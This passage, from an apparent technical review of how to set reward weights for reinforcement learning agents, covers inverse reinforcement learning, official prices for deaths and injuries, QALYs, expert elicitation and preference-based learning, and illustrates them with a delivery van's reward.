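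The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants. The improvement ranged from 2.6% to 22% and averaged about 11%. The participant with the largest gain kept about six car lengths behind and behaved as if the car ahead would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3.

The change in the inferred weights matters more for setting a reward. Singh and colleagues give the weights on getting dangerously close and on falling behind for two of the participants. The ratios below come from those weights.

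| Participant | Model | Weight on getting too close | Weight on falling behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Risk-neutral | 0.047 | 0.559 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Risk-sensitive | 0.092 | 0.517 | 0.18 |
| 5 | Risk-neutral | 0.188 | 0.231 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Risk-sensitive | 0.075 | 0.635 | 0.12 |

With the same driving data, changing the model of risk doubled the estimated tradeoff ratio for one driver and divided it by about seven for the other. The risk-sensitive model's better predictions are only indirect evidence for its ratios, since nobody knew the participants' true weights.

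The inferred set of probabilities can also be read in two ways. The driver who seemed to expect braking more than half the time may have misjudged the other car, or may have judged it correctly and wanted a large safety margin. The model does not distinguish between these explanations, but a designer would want the van to correct the misjudgement and might want it to keep the margin.

### Estimating what the other choice would have led to

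A learner also has to estimate what would have happened if the person had acted differently, and raw records can bias that estimate. Doctors tend to treat the patients who are doing worst, so treatment may appear to cause bad outcomes. A learner that treated this correlation as causal would conclude that the doctors want their patients to deteriorate.

*Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by estimating the effect of each possible treatment before inferring the weights. Its statistical model uses the patient's whole history and corrects for how doctors chose the treatments. The predicted outcomes are the features of the reward, so each weight expresses how much the doctor cares about an effect of treatment.

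They first tested the method on simulated patients, where treatment shrinks a tumour but worsens side effects. The simulated doctor had a weight of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects, with both scaled to a common range. The method came closest to recovering these weights over ten runs, each with 10,000 patient trajectories. A version without the correction also gave side effects more weight than tumour volume, but its estimates varied much more between runs. Another version, which used only the patient's current condition, failed to recover the weights. Comparing estimates with the true weights is a better test than checking whether they reproduce the doctor's actions, and it was possible here because the true weights were known in advance.

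No such check exists for real doctors. Bica and colleagues applied the method to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics, and it matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. It gave the most weight to temperature, followed by white blood cell count. This agrees with medical guidelines, but doctors watch both measurements because they can signal a dangerous infection. The weights show which signs go with prescribing antibiotics, but not how much risk from antibiotics a doctor would accept to prevent one death.

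The method also assumes that the records include every variable that affects both the treatment and its outcome. This is a strong assumption for hospital data, and Benac and colleagues suspected that their intensive-care records lacked bedside information that the clinicians had used.

### Several experts with different weights

So far, the learner has assumed that its records come from one person, or from people with the same weights. If one driver's choices imply that r is at most 10 million and another's imply that it is at least 30 million, no single ratio fits both. Averaging the two drivers' ratios could produce one that fits neither.

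Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer separate weights for different types of expert and a set of forbidden states that all of them avoid. Their algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type, uses those probabilities to refit each type's weights, and repeats. It also looks for states that no expert visited, and marks one as forbidden if doing so makes the observed trajectories sufficiently more probable.

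They tested the algorithm on a small simulated grid with 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. Both experts had to avoid water. The algorithm recovered each expert's main preference and correctly marked the water as forbidden. Its error in identifying forbidden states was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. Most of that gain probably doesn't come from separating the experts, because in another test, averaged over 50 sets of trajectories, the algorithm's error was 0.027 when it assumed one type of expert and 0.023 when it assumed two.

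The algorithm also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither expert had gone there. This is a serious mistake when estimating a tradeoff, because marking a state as forbidden means that no saving of time can justify entering it. The experts may have avoided the state only because entering it would have saved too little time on the recorded trips. Drivers who never took a mountain road to save five minutes might still take it to save two hours.

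Shah and colleagues also have to tell the algorithm how many types of expert to look for. If the algorithm finds one group of drivers at 10 million minutes per death and another at 30 million, somebody still has to decide which ratio the van should use.

### Small risks of death

All these methods need variation, but a designer can't freely vary the risk of death. For example, a designer may not send drivers down more dangerous roads to learn how they value their lives. A simulator can vary the danger safely, but a simulated crash has little consequence for the participant, so people may drive differently there.

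The best substitute is variation that already exists. For example, some states chose to raise their speed limits and others did not, and labour economists use the differences in pay between safer and more dangerous jobs. A fleet's records could also include thousands of trips that differ in time saved and estimated risk. A few hundred trips could be enough under Laidlaw and Russell's bound, as long as the drivers' beliefs about the risks are correct.

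Varied choices can expose some false beliefs. Suppose a driver with an r of 40 million treats every small risk as five in a million. This driver will take the fast road if it saves more than 200 minutes, whether the true risk is one in a million or ten in a million. A learner that uses the true risks infers an r of 200 million in the first case and 20 million in the second. No single value of r fits both, so the designer can tell that something is wrong with the model. The designer would not detect the error if the driver instead believed that every risk was a tenth of its true size, because an r of 4 million would fit all of the driver's choices.

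Experience is unlikely to correct such a belief. An emergency doctor sees many heart attacks and can learn from mistakes, but a driver who takes the fast road 250 days a year for 40 years makes only 10,000 trips, and will almost certainly retire with no direct evidence of whether the risk was one in a million or one in ten million. The designer could show drivers the official risk before they choose, but would have to assume that they believed it and understood how small it was.

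## Taking the weights from experts' calculations

National records include deaths that a single driver or fleet is unlikely to see. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, cite US statistics showing that 7,522 pedestrians died and more than 67,000 were injured in 2022. Such counts measure only the risk. Economists estimate the value of avoiding a death from other large data sets, such as the pay of workers in safe and dangerous jobs.

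An expert's estimate also comes with a written method. A designer can check whose choices it reflects, which costs it includes and which year's prices it uses, and can reject one step while keeping the rest. A weight learned from driving records is harder to question, because it may reflect drivers' false beliefs about the risk without showing them.

Finally, a designer can check an expert's figure by arithmetic before training anything. Knox reports in his slides that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had instead designed their latest reward function by trial and error. He also describes a study in which experts wrote rewards for a small simulated world where an agent needs food and water. When the food and water were far apart, 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed to express the task.

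### Expressing every outcome of a drive in money

Knox and colleagues propose giving every outcome of a drive a price, so that the designer can add the outcomes up. The return would be the expected change in net profit across everyone the drive affects, including passengers, other road users, nearby residents and the vehicle's owner. The prices serve as reward weights, but the designer looks them up instead of tuning them. Rewards in currency are common where money is the goal, as in stock trading or tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no earlier use of them as an objective for autonomous driving.

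The researchers were surprised at how easily some outcomes convert to money, and their main example is the value of a statistical life. Other outcomes are harder to convert. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours with the police and the courts, or prison, and it also costs the legal system something. If the law exists to prevent collisions, part of the cost of breaking it may already be counted in the cost of a collision. Late braking can frighten passengers even when the car was always going to stop in time. Surveys could measure this, but people report their own experience unreliably, so the researchers suggest tracking whether passengers use the service again.

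Some weights also depend on facts that the car doesn't have. Being dropped off short of a pharmacy is a nuisance for someone buying a snack but may be dangerous for someone who urgently needs medicine. Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to tell the car when a trip matters a great deal.

The designer has to decide what to price before looking up prices. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) adapts an approach from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, in which the designer lists the aims of the task and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, "avoid traffic" matters because it saves time, and "avoid tolls" matters because it saves money. A reward that penalised both traffic and time would count the same delay twice.

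Shi and Knox then draw a graph of which outcomes cause which, assign each outcome a measurement cost, and find the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer cares about. An outcome counts as covered if the designer measures it or has covered all of its direct causes. This method works less well with official prices, which usually apply to final outcomes. For example, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measurable stand-in for collisions, but a designer with a price for a death would need a further model to convert it into a price for peak acceleration. Shi and Knox avoid this problem by fitting the weights to people's preferences, as do Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

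Converting existing rewards into money also makes them easier to judge. The reward for crossing junctions with a blocked view penalises a collision as much as 1,000 time steps of a fifth of a second each, or 200 seconds of delay. At the van's price of 30 cents a minute, this reward treats a collision as a loss of one dollar.

Another reward listed by Knox and colleagues, for driving through crowds, subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for hitting a pedestrian or a fixed obstacle at v metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the collision penalty is 100,500, which equals 1,675 minutes of driving, or about 500 dollars. These rewards were used to train cars in simulators and were probably never meant as prices, but a firm that put the same numbers into a real car would be accepting those prices.

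Knox's slides report a simpler check that needs no prices. Seven of nine published driving rewards gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a more general measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, but warns that the measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

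### How actuaries price damage

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest way to penalise collisions is to subtract a fixed number that the designer chose by hand. A scrape at low speed then gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some rewards penalise hitting a person more than hitting a wall, or penalise collisions more at higher speeds. Others base the penalty on the damage, which is available in a simulator but very hard to calculate on a real road.

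Insurers have records of what repairs actually cost. An actuary's basic estimate of future claims is

expected cost = claim frequency × average claim size

Suppose 10,000 vans have 500 claims in a year, and the average claim is 3,000 dollars. The frequency is 0.05 claims per van, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 3,000, or 150 dollars per van per year.

In a reinforcement learning problem, the average claim of 3,000 dollars goes into the reward as the penalty for a crash. The frequency of crashes stays out of the reward because it depends on how the agent drives. If the designer set the penalty for each crash at 150 dollars, the expected return would count the probability of a crash twice, and the penalty would be 20 times too small. If the designer instead charged the agent 150 dollars a year regardless of how it drove the van, the agent would have no reason to be careful.

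An actuary would also divide the claims into groups, because a single average hides large differences. A bumper repair might cost $800 and a written-off van $40,000. If the agent's choices affect which of these happens, the reward should include both costs. Alternatively, the designer can use the repair bill as the outcome feature, with a weight of −1 per dollar.

Claims data cover what the insurer paid, so they can leave out damage below the policy's excess and the delay to other drivers. They are also a poor source for the price of a death, because a payment to a bereaved family compensates for a past loss, while the van's reward weight should reflect how much to spend on making a death less likely.

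### How economists price a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life starts from what people pay to make a death less likely. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, and each would pay 120 dollars to remove it. Together they would pay 12 million dollars and prevent one expected death. For one person, the same calculation is

value of a statistical life = payment / reduction in risk = 120 / 0.00001 = 12 million dollars

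The calculation shows only how people trade money against a small change in risk, and nobody in the group has put a price on certain death. The van also has to decide between money and a small change in risk.

Surveys are one way to find the payment, and comparing wages is another. Suppose two jobs need the same skills and offer similar conditions, but one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays 1,200 dollars more. The workers who take it accept 1,200 dollars for that risk, which again gives 12 million dollars per expected death. Real jobs differ in many ways, so economists use a statistical model to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of factors such as education, experience and industry. Wage data are also behavioural evidence, but they come from far more people than a fleet employs and from choices in which the risk varies.

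In 2013, the US Department of Transportation averaged nine wage studies to set the value of a statistical life at 9.1 million dollars, in 2012 prices. It updates the figure for inflation and for growth in real incomes, since richer people pay more for safety. The figure rose from 11.6 million dollars for 2020 to 13.2 million for 2023.

The department also prices injuries, as fractions of the value of a statistical life. With 12 million dollars for a death, its fractions give:

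| Injury | Fraction | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $36,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $564,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.26 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.19 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $7.12 million |

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, publishes crash costs that include medical care, lost work, legal costs and property damage. In its report on 2019 crashes, these economic costs came to about 1.6 million dollars per death, or about 11.3 million with the value of the lost life itself added. A designer who takes a "cost per death" from such a report has to check which figure it is, because the two differ by a factor of seven.

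### How health economists price a year of life

An insulin pump's reward has to weigh money against health, and most of the effects on health aren't deaths. Health economists measure these effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year with an illness counts as something in between.

One way to find that number is the time trade-off. Someone who considers ten years with a condition exactly as good as eight years in full health gives the condition a quality of 8/10, or 0.8. Another is the standard gamble, in which the person chooses between living with the condition for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. If they consider the two equally good when the treatment has a 90% chance of success, the quality of life with the condition is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9.

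Suppose a new treatment raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.7 for five years. This gains 0.1 × 5, or half a QALY. If it costs 12,000 pounds more than the old treatment, the price is 24,000 pounds per QALY. Whether that is worth paying depends on the threshold, which is the most a health service will normally pay for one QALY. The threshold is the tradeoff ratio in the reward:

reward = threshold × QALYs gained − cost

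England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the health service should fund. It long used a range of 20,000 to 30,000 pounds per QALY. In December 2025, the UK government announced that the range would rise to 25,000 to 35,000 pounds. At the old lower limit, the treatment returns 10,000 − 12,000, a loss of 2,000 pounds. At the new one, it returns 12,500 − 12,000, a gain of 500 pounds. An agent with this reward would change its treatment choice even though nothing about the patient or the drug had changed.

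NICE also discounts future costs and health, usually by 3.5% a year. A designer who copies its figures into a reward for long-term treatment has to decide whether to keep that discount. The pump may make decisions every few minutes, and discounting by 3.5% at each decision would make next week's health almost worthless.

### Asking experts when no table exists

Nobody publishes an official price for hard braking. If the firm wants its van to avoid it, perhaps because hard braking damages fragile parcels, someone has to supply the ratio, and decision analysts have developed methods for asking people for it.

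Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa describe the tradeoff method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst presents two outcomes that differ in only two features, then adjusts one feature of one outcome until the expert finds the outcomes equally good. For example, one trip takes 30 minutes with six hard brakes, and the other has no hard brakes but takes longer. If the logistics manager finds them equally good when the second trip takes 36 minutes, six hard brakes are worth six minutes, so one hard brake is worth a minute, or 30 cents.

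The analyst should then repeat the question from a different starting point, say with 12 hard brakes. If the manager answers 12 minutes, a fixed weight works. If the manager would now accept 25 extra minutes, perhaps because parcels break after repeated knocks, no fixed weight on the number of hard brakes fits both answers. The reward needs a better feature, such as the expected number of broken parcels. A reward with d features needs d − 1 independent answers like these, one for each ratio.

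Swing weighting asks about whole ranges instead. The expert imagines a trip on which every feature is at its worst, and says which one they would most like to improve to its best level. That improvement gets 100 points, and the expert scores the others in proportion. Suppose cutting the trip from 90 to 30 minutes gets 100 points and cutting hard brakes from 12 to zero gets 20. Dividing by the ranges gives

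100 / 60 = 1.67 points per minute

20 / 12 = 1.67 points per hard brake

so a hard brake is again worth a minute. The division matters because a score of 20 applies to removing 12 hard brakes, and it would have to double if the range were 24. An analyst who asks "how important is smooth driving from 0 to 100?" without giving a range gets a number that can't be turned into a reward weight.

Experts also disagree about facts, such as how much risk the fast road adds. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) sets out a way to weight experts on such questions by their record. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the analyst knows, giving a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time and a middle value that the true value should exceed half the time. The method scores how well these probabilities match the true answers, and how narrow the ranges are. An expert's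 weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the score for matching is too low. Experts therefore can't earn a high weight by giving ranges so wide that they always contain the true value.

Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for narrowness, and another scores 0.05 and 2. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.1, or 83% and 17% of the total. If the first expects an added risk of one in a million and the second four in a million, the combined estimate is 1.5 in a million. Equal weights would give 2.5 in a million.

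Cooke's method needs questions with known answers to test experts, so it is better suited to estimating the probability of a death than to deciding how much weight to give one. Such questions can show that a road safety engineer's estimates of crash rates deserve trust, but not whether the same engineer is right that avoiding a hard brake is worth an extra minute of travel.

### The van's reward

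The van can now have a reward in dollars, with three features:

reward = −0.30 × minutes − 1 × repair bill in dollars − 12,000,000 × deaths

If the agent makes ten decisions a second, a minute contains 600 steps, and the first term subtracts 0.05 cents at each one.

Now compare the two roads. The fast one adds a one-in-a-million risk of a death, which costs 0.000001 × 12,000,000, or 12 dollars per trip. Suppose it also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash that needs repairs averaging 3,000 dollars. This costs another 30 cents. The value of the time depends on how much the van saves:

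| Difference from the slow road | Saves 10 minutes | Saves 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | +$3.00 | +$18.00 |
| Repairable damage | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Risk of a death | −$12.00 | −$12.00 |
| Total | −$9.30 | +$5.70 |

The van should take the slow road when the fast one saves 10 minutes, and the fast road when it saves 60. The two roads are equally good when the fast one saves 41 minutes, which is worth 12.30 dollars. With the department's 13.2 million dollars for 2023, the break-even point would be 45 minutes. With NHTSA's 1.6 million dollars of economic costs alone, it would be just over 6 minutes, and the van would take the fast road whether it saved 10 minutes or 60.

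The reward still leaves out injuries. Suppose the fast road adds five serious injuries for every death. At 1.26 million dollars per injury, this adds an expected cost of 6.30 dollars per trip and raises the break-even point to 62 minutes, so the van should take the slow road even when the fast one saves an hour.

Every term in this reward is a cost, so the highest possible return is zero. A van that never leaves the depot gets that return, because it has no crashes and, if the designer counts only driving time, no minutes. The designer has to add what the delivery is worth to the firm and the customer, which is why Knox and colleagues' proposal uses net profit instead of cost. If a delivery is worth 50 dollars and the slow road takes two hours, the time costs 36 dollars and the trip is worth making as long as its risks cost less than 14 dollars. The 50 dollars are the same on both roads,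 so they don't affect which one the van takes.

Using these prices also avoids a problem that Abouelazm and colleagues take from Knox and colleagues, in which an obstacle blocks the road. If the reward is badly scaled, the penalty for waiting can eventually exceed the penalty for a collision, so the agent drives into the obstacle. At these prices, the van would have to wait 10,000 minutes, or almost seven days, before the penalty for waiting matched a 3,000-dollar repair, and in practice it would turn round long before then.

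Learning from this reward is difficult if the agent has to experience the deaths. On the fast road, almost every simulated trip has no death and one in a million costs 12 million dollars. The standard deviation of this cost is about 12,000 dollars per trip. To estimate its average to within about a dollar, the agent would need

(12,000 / 1)² = 144 million trips

The designer can instead charge for the estimated risk as the van drives. A stretch of road with a one-in-ten-million risk of a death would cost 1.20 dollars each time. The expected return stays the same if the estimates are right, and the agent can learn it from far fewer trips. However, any error in the estimated risk also becomes an error in the reward.

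### Agents trained on estimated harm

Li and Okhrin trained a driving agent in this way, charging it for the risk of a collision as well as for collisions that happened. At each moment, their system predicts where nearby road users will be and estimates the probability that each one will collide with the car. It multiplies that probability by the harm the collision would do:

risk = probability of collision × harm

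Harm is scored from 0 to 1 and rises with the change in speed a person would undergo. Earlier work estimated the formula's coefficients from crash data. For two road users A and B, the change for A is the speed at which they meet multiplied by B's share of their combined mass. If a 3,000-kilogram van hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.8 metres per second and the van's by 0.2. The formula therefore assigns nearly all the harm to the pedestrian, which a fixed collision penalty can't do.

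The agent's cost combines the average risk to everyone, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer. Unlike the harm score, the weights on these three parts express a moral view that can't be derived from crash data. Li and Okhrin took the harm equations from an earlier trajectory planner, which scored candidate paths on similar principles and weighted those principles according to regional guidelines.

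The researchers trained their agents in a simulator on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 75 others. Some agents had only an ordinary driving reward. Others had the cost subtracted from the reward, and others had to keep the cost below a limit. In each case, a "selfish" version counted only the risk to the car itself. The table gives average risk scores, with the limit at its strictest setting.

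| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Driving reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Cost subtracted, everyone's risk | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Cost limited, car's risk only | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Cost limited, everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Counting estimated harm reduced the risk to others by more than half, even when the researchers simply subtracted the harm from the reward. Protecting others didn't make the car less safe at this setting, although with the loosest limit the selfish version had a slightly lower risk to itself. However, the scores vary a lot. The lowest average risk to others, 0.071, has a spread of 0.074.

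These scores come from the same formula that the agents learned to minimise, so they are weak evidence that the roads would be safer. The agents' behaviour in particular scenes is more convincing. When following a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, the agent with only a driving reward tried to squeeze past, while the one that limited everyone's risk stayed back.

The experiment supports using calculated harm, but doesn't test how much weight it should get against other goals. A harm score of 0.2 isn't converted into minutes, and the researchers tried three limits on harm without deriving any of them from what people would pay for safety. The driving reward also contains hand-set numbers: 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With these numbers alone, a trip would score higher than no trip whenever its chance of success is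 above 15/40, or 37.5%, even if every failure injured a pedestrian.

Official prices could provide the missing conversion from harm scores to money. Suppose the harm score is the probability of a serious injury, as is common for curves of this shape. A 1-in-100,000 chance of a collision with a harm score of 0.2 is then a 2-in-a-million chance of a serious injury. At 1.26 million dollars per serious injury, that risk costs 2.52 dollars, or a little over eight minutes of the van's time.

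None of the work described here tests a complete driving reward of this kind. Knox and colleagues proposed one but didn't train an agent on it, and the closest experiment is Li and Okhrin's. Their results suggest that training could be difficult in practice. Risk was close to zero at most moments and occasionally very high, so they made the agent replay its high-risk experiences more often. Without this, it failed to keep its cost below the limit during training. An agent penalised 0.05 cents for each step and 12 million dollars for a death would face a much wider range of penalties.

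## Taking the weights from people's comparisons of outcomes

Official prices come from workers and survey respondents who never faced the choice between the van's two roads. A designer can instead ask the people its choices will affect: its drivers, its customers and the residents along the way. For example, the designer could ask them which is better, a 90-minute trip or a 30-minute trip that adds a one-in-a-million risk of a death.

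Asking people to compare described trips avoids several problems with driving records. The designer states the risk of each trip, so the learner doesn't have to infer what a driver believed about it. The designer also specifies both options, so the learner doesn't have to allow for the possibility that one road was closed. The descriptions can include trips that nobody has made, so nobody has to drive on a dangerous road to provide the data. If every recorded trip burns a litre of fuel per ten minutes, the records can't separate the weight on time from the weight on fuel, but the designer can ask people to choose between 60 minutes with two litres and 50 minutes with eight.

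People can also compare outcomes that have no official price. An epidemiologist can estimate how many cases of critical illness a month of lockdown would prevent, but the people under lockdown have a better claim than the epidemiologist to decide how much freedom to give up to prevent them.

People also seem to find comparing outcomes easier than scoring them. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that numbers are an unnatural way to express a preference and that comparisons are typically more consistent over time. But they would show people only achievable outcomes, because impossible ones could bias the answers, raise false hopes and waste time. Questions about impossible outcomes do waste time when the aim is to find the best available policy, as theirs is. A designer who wants the weights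 can still learn from the trip with eight litres, even if no van will ever make it, though including it could bias the answers.

### How answers become weights

People answer inconsistently when two options are close. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trip A to trip B depends only on the gap between their returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

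A respondent picks either trip with probability 50% when their returns are equal, and the probability of picking the better trip approaches 100% as the gap grows. The same curve described how often a driver took each road, but here the respondent chooses between descriptions of trips. If, as before, one death counts as much as 40 million minutes and ten minutes equal one unit of return, a one-in-a-million risk of death counts as 40 minutes. A fast trip that saves 60 minutes at that risk is therefore better by 20 minutes, or 2 units, and a respondent picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%.

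The learner chooses the weights that make the collected answers most probable, which it does by minimising the sum of −log P over all the answers. An answer with a probability of 88% under the current weights adds 0.13 to the sum, and one with a probability of 12% adds 2.13, so surprising answers affect the weights most.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for respondents who can't decide. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds the answer "incomparable", using trips that trade speed against safety as an example. Suppose one trip is three units better than another for speed and three units worse for safety. These differences sum to zero, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the two trips are equally likely to be chosen, as it would for two identical trips. The paper's model gives "equally good" and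 "incomparable" their own scores, and the score for "incomparable" rises with the spread between the objectives. With one permissible choice of settings, it predicts that 94% of answers to this pair will be "incomparable".

That may describe people better, but the learner ends up with separate rewards for speed and safety and a range of defensible compromises between them, and the designer still has to choose one ratio for the van. Fitting also becomes less reliable. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss, so a fitting program can settle on weights that are not the best available.

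Respondents may also consider more than the description contains. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person comparing two clips of a robot that loses a point per step on its way to some treasure. The robot loses one point in the first clip and two in the second, but the person may well prefer the second because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy therefore add to each clip's return a term for what the person expects to happen afterwards. They prove that, under two axioms, the learner can then recover the person's goals even if those expectations are wrong.

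Describing a trip by its final totals mostly avoids this problem, since nothing comes afterwards. But someone who reads "12 hard brakes" may still picture broken parcels. If the reward also has a weight on broken parcels, the designer will count the same damage twice.

### Letting a program choose the questions

A designer who writes the questions by hand needs to know in advance which outcomes matter and which comparisons are worth making. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate both choices with Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which learns the reward without running the agent in any environment.

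In the first stage, two copies of a language model hold a scripted conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They start from a short description of the task and a list of what the agent can observe. They propose objectives, drop those the agent can't measure, and write each remaining objective as a short piece of code that computes an outcome feature. The researchers don't fix the number of features.

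The language model also estimates the range of each feature's total. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step and a run has 192 steps, its total lies between 0 and 192. A feature that records a single failure has a total of either 0 or 1.

In the second stage, the program draws totals at random from these ranges. Each draw is an imagined trajectory, and many could never happen. From a large batch, the program picks the pair whose order varies most across the weights that still fit the answers so far, and asks a labeller to compare them. The two outcomes may differ in at most two features, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect such pairs to be easier to judge. The program adds the answer to its data and repeats. At the end, it fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, or with a linear program if it assumes the labeller makes no mistakes.

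### Scoring a reward by the order it gives

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score the fitted rewards with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the measure that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced. It takes pairs that a person has ranked and counts the number P on which the reward agrees and the number Q on which it disagrees. Without ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

so 1 means complete agreement and −1 a complete reversal. A score of 0.5 means agreement on three pairs in four. If one side calls a pair equal and the other doesn't, that pair enlarges the denominator and moves the score towards zero.

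The pairs may include gambles. For example, a successful trip, a parked car, a crash and Knox's gamble with a 90% chance of success make six pairs. Knox's reward ranks five of these pairs as the person does and differs only on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the gamble, it matches the person's ranking on all three remaining pairs and scores 1.

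Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tried the measure on the simulated world where an agent needs food and water. Their success rate at picking a reward that trained a good agent was 41% higher with the score than when they saw only the reward functions, and 82% preferred having the score. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the score is only as good as the pairs that go into it.

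### What the experiments found

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of cars on a highway. Earlier researchers had written two target rewards for each task. For insulin, one target weighs the risk from abnormal blood sugar against the dose, and the other weighs the costs of insulin and of emergency care.

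Software made all the comparisons in place of people. In one set of experiments, a program made either 1,000 error-free comparisons or 2,000 noisy ones according to the target reward. In another, the language model Gemini 3 read a description of the goals and answered in the stakeholder's place, with a majority vote over three tries for each pair. In the main baseline, a language model wrote the whole reward function from the same description.

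The table shows scores for four of the six targets. The first two columns of scores are based on a detailed description that gave the tradeoff ratios in words, such as how much insulin is worth one reading of low blood sugar.

| Target reward | Model writes the reward | EARS, model compares | EARS, 2,000 noisy simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Insulin, first | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
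| Insulin, second | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Highway, second | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

EARS made the biggest difference where direct prompting did badly. On the first insulin target, the model that wrote its own reward scored 0.21 with the exact ratios and 0.16 with no description of the goals, so knowing the ratios hardly helped it. Turning the same description into answers about pairs raised the score to 0.84. The second highway target rewards only average speed, so the model could write the formula down directly. EARS also did badly on some targets with the detailed description, scoring 0.32 on the first pandemic target and 0.20 on the first highway target, where direct prompting scored 0.17.

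Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared EARS, which uses comparisons of imagined outcomes, with two methods that learned from pairs of real simulator runs. EARS needed far fewer answers than one and tended to match or beat the other. But its results depended heavily on the choice of features. When the program drew imagined outcomes from the raw observations instead of the designed features, the insulin scores fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. Most raw observations are irrelevant to the goals, but the program kept generating questions about them because the answers were so uncertain.

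The scores for simulated answers are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers fitted part of the method to the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring. The target rewards apply to real steps in the simulator, so the researchers had to fit a mapping before they could label imagined totals. The scores for the language model's answers don't have this problem. The researchers didn't train an agent on the learned reward in either case, so the experiments show how well the reward ranks runs, not how an agent trained on it would behave.

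It is also unclear whether people could do the labelling. In Zintgraf and colleagues' study, 50 online participants compared job offers with three attributes and got through about 15 pairs in a minute. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons would take over an hour and 2,000 would take over two hours. The participants also followed a written description of someone else's tastes, which is easier than working out your own.

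Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the tool on a real problem with 11 objectives, choosing among 75 ways to set the lights in one of the city's busiest areas. Each stopped after about 20 pairs. They chose different settings when they compared pairs but the same one when they ranked a growing list, and both preferred ranking. A full ranking contains more information than the same number of separate pairs, so a designer who has little time with respondents may do better to ask for rankings.

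### Why a rare death calls for gambles

Comparing outcomes that are certain works well when a feature comes in small amounts, as hard brakes do but deaths don't. If no trip lasts longer than two hours, every comparison between an extra death and extra time has the same answer. The designer learns only that a death is worse than 120 minutes, which fits a ratio of 5 million as well as one of 40 million.

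EARS has this limitation because it treats a single failure as either 0 or 1. The designer could instead let the number of deaths vary continuously from 0 to 1. But if r is somewhere between 10 and 60 million, testing whether 100 minutes outweigh a risk requires two trips that differ by less than one death in 100,000. Drawing evenly from the whole range almost never produces such a pair, so the designer would have to set a much narrower range by hand, which already requires a rough idea of r.

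The problem doesn't show up in the scores either. The second insulin target subtracts 10 trillion if the patient dies. Its other penalties total at most about 0.45 per step if no dose exceeds one unit, or about 2,600 over a run of 5,760 steps. Any penalty for death above 2,600 therefore ranks the runs in the same order, so a learned reward with a penalty of 3,000 would get the same score as one with 10 trillion. But the two would lead to very different treatment. A one-in-a-million risk of death lowers the expected reward by 10 million under the larger penalty but by only 0.003 under the smaller one, which is less than the penalty for a hundredth of a unit of insulin.

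A gamble separates them. In Knox's example, a successful trip returns 10 and staying parked returns 0, so if the person prefers staying parked to the 90% gamble, then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (return of a crash) ≤ 0

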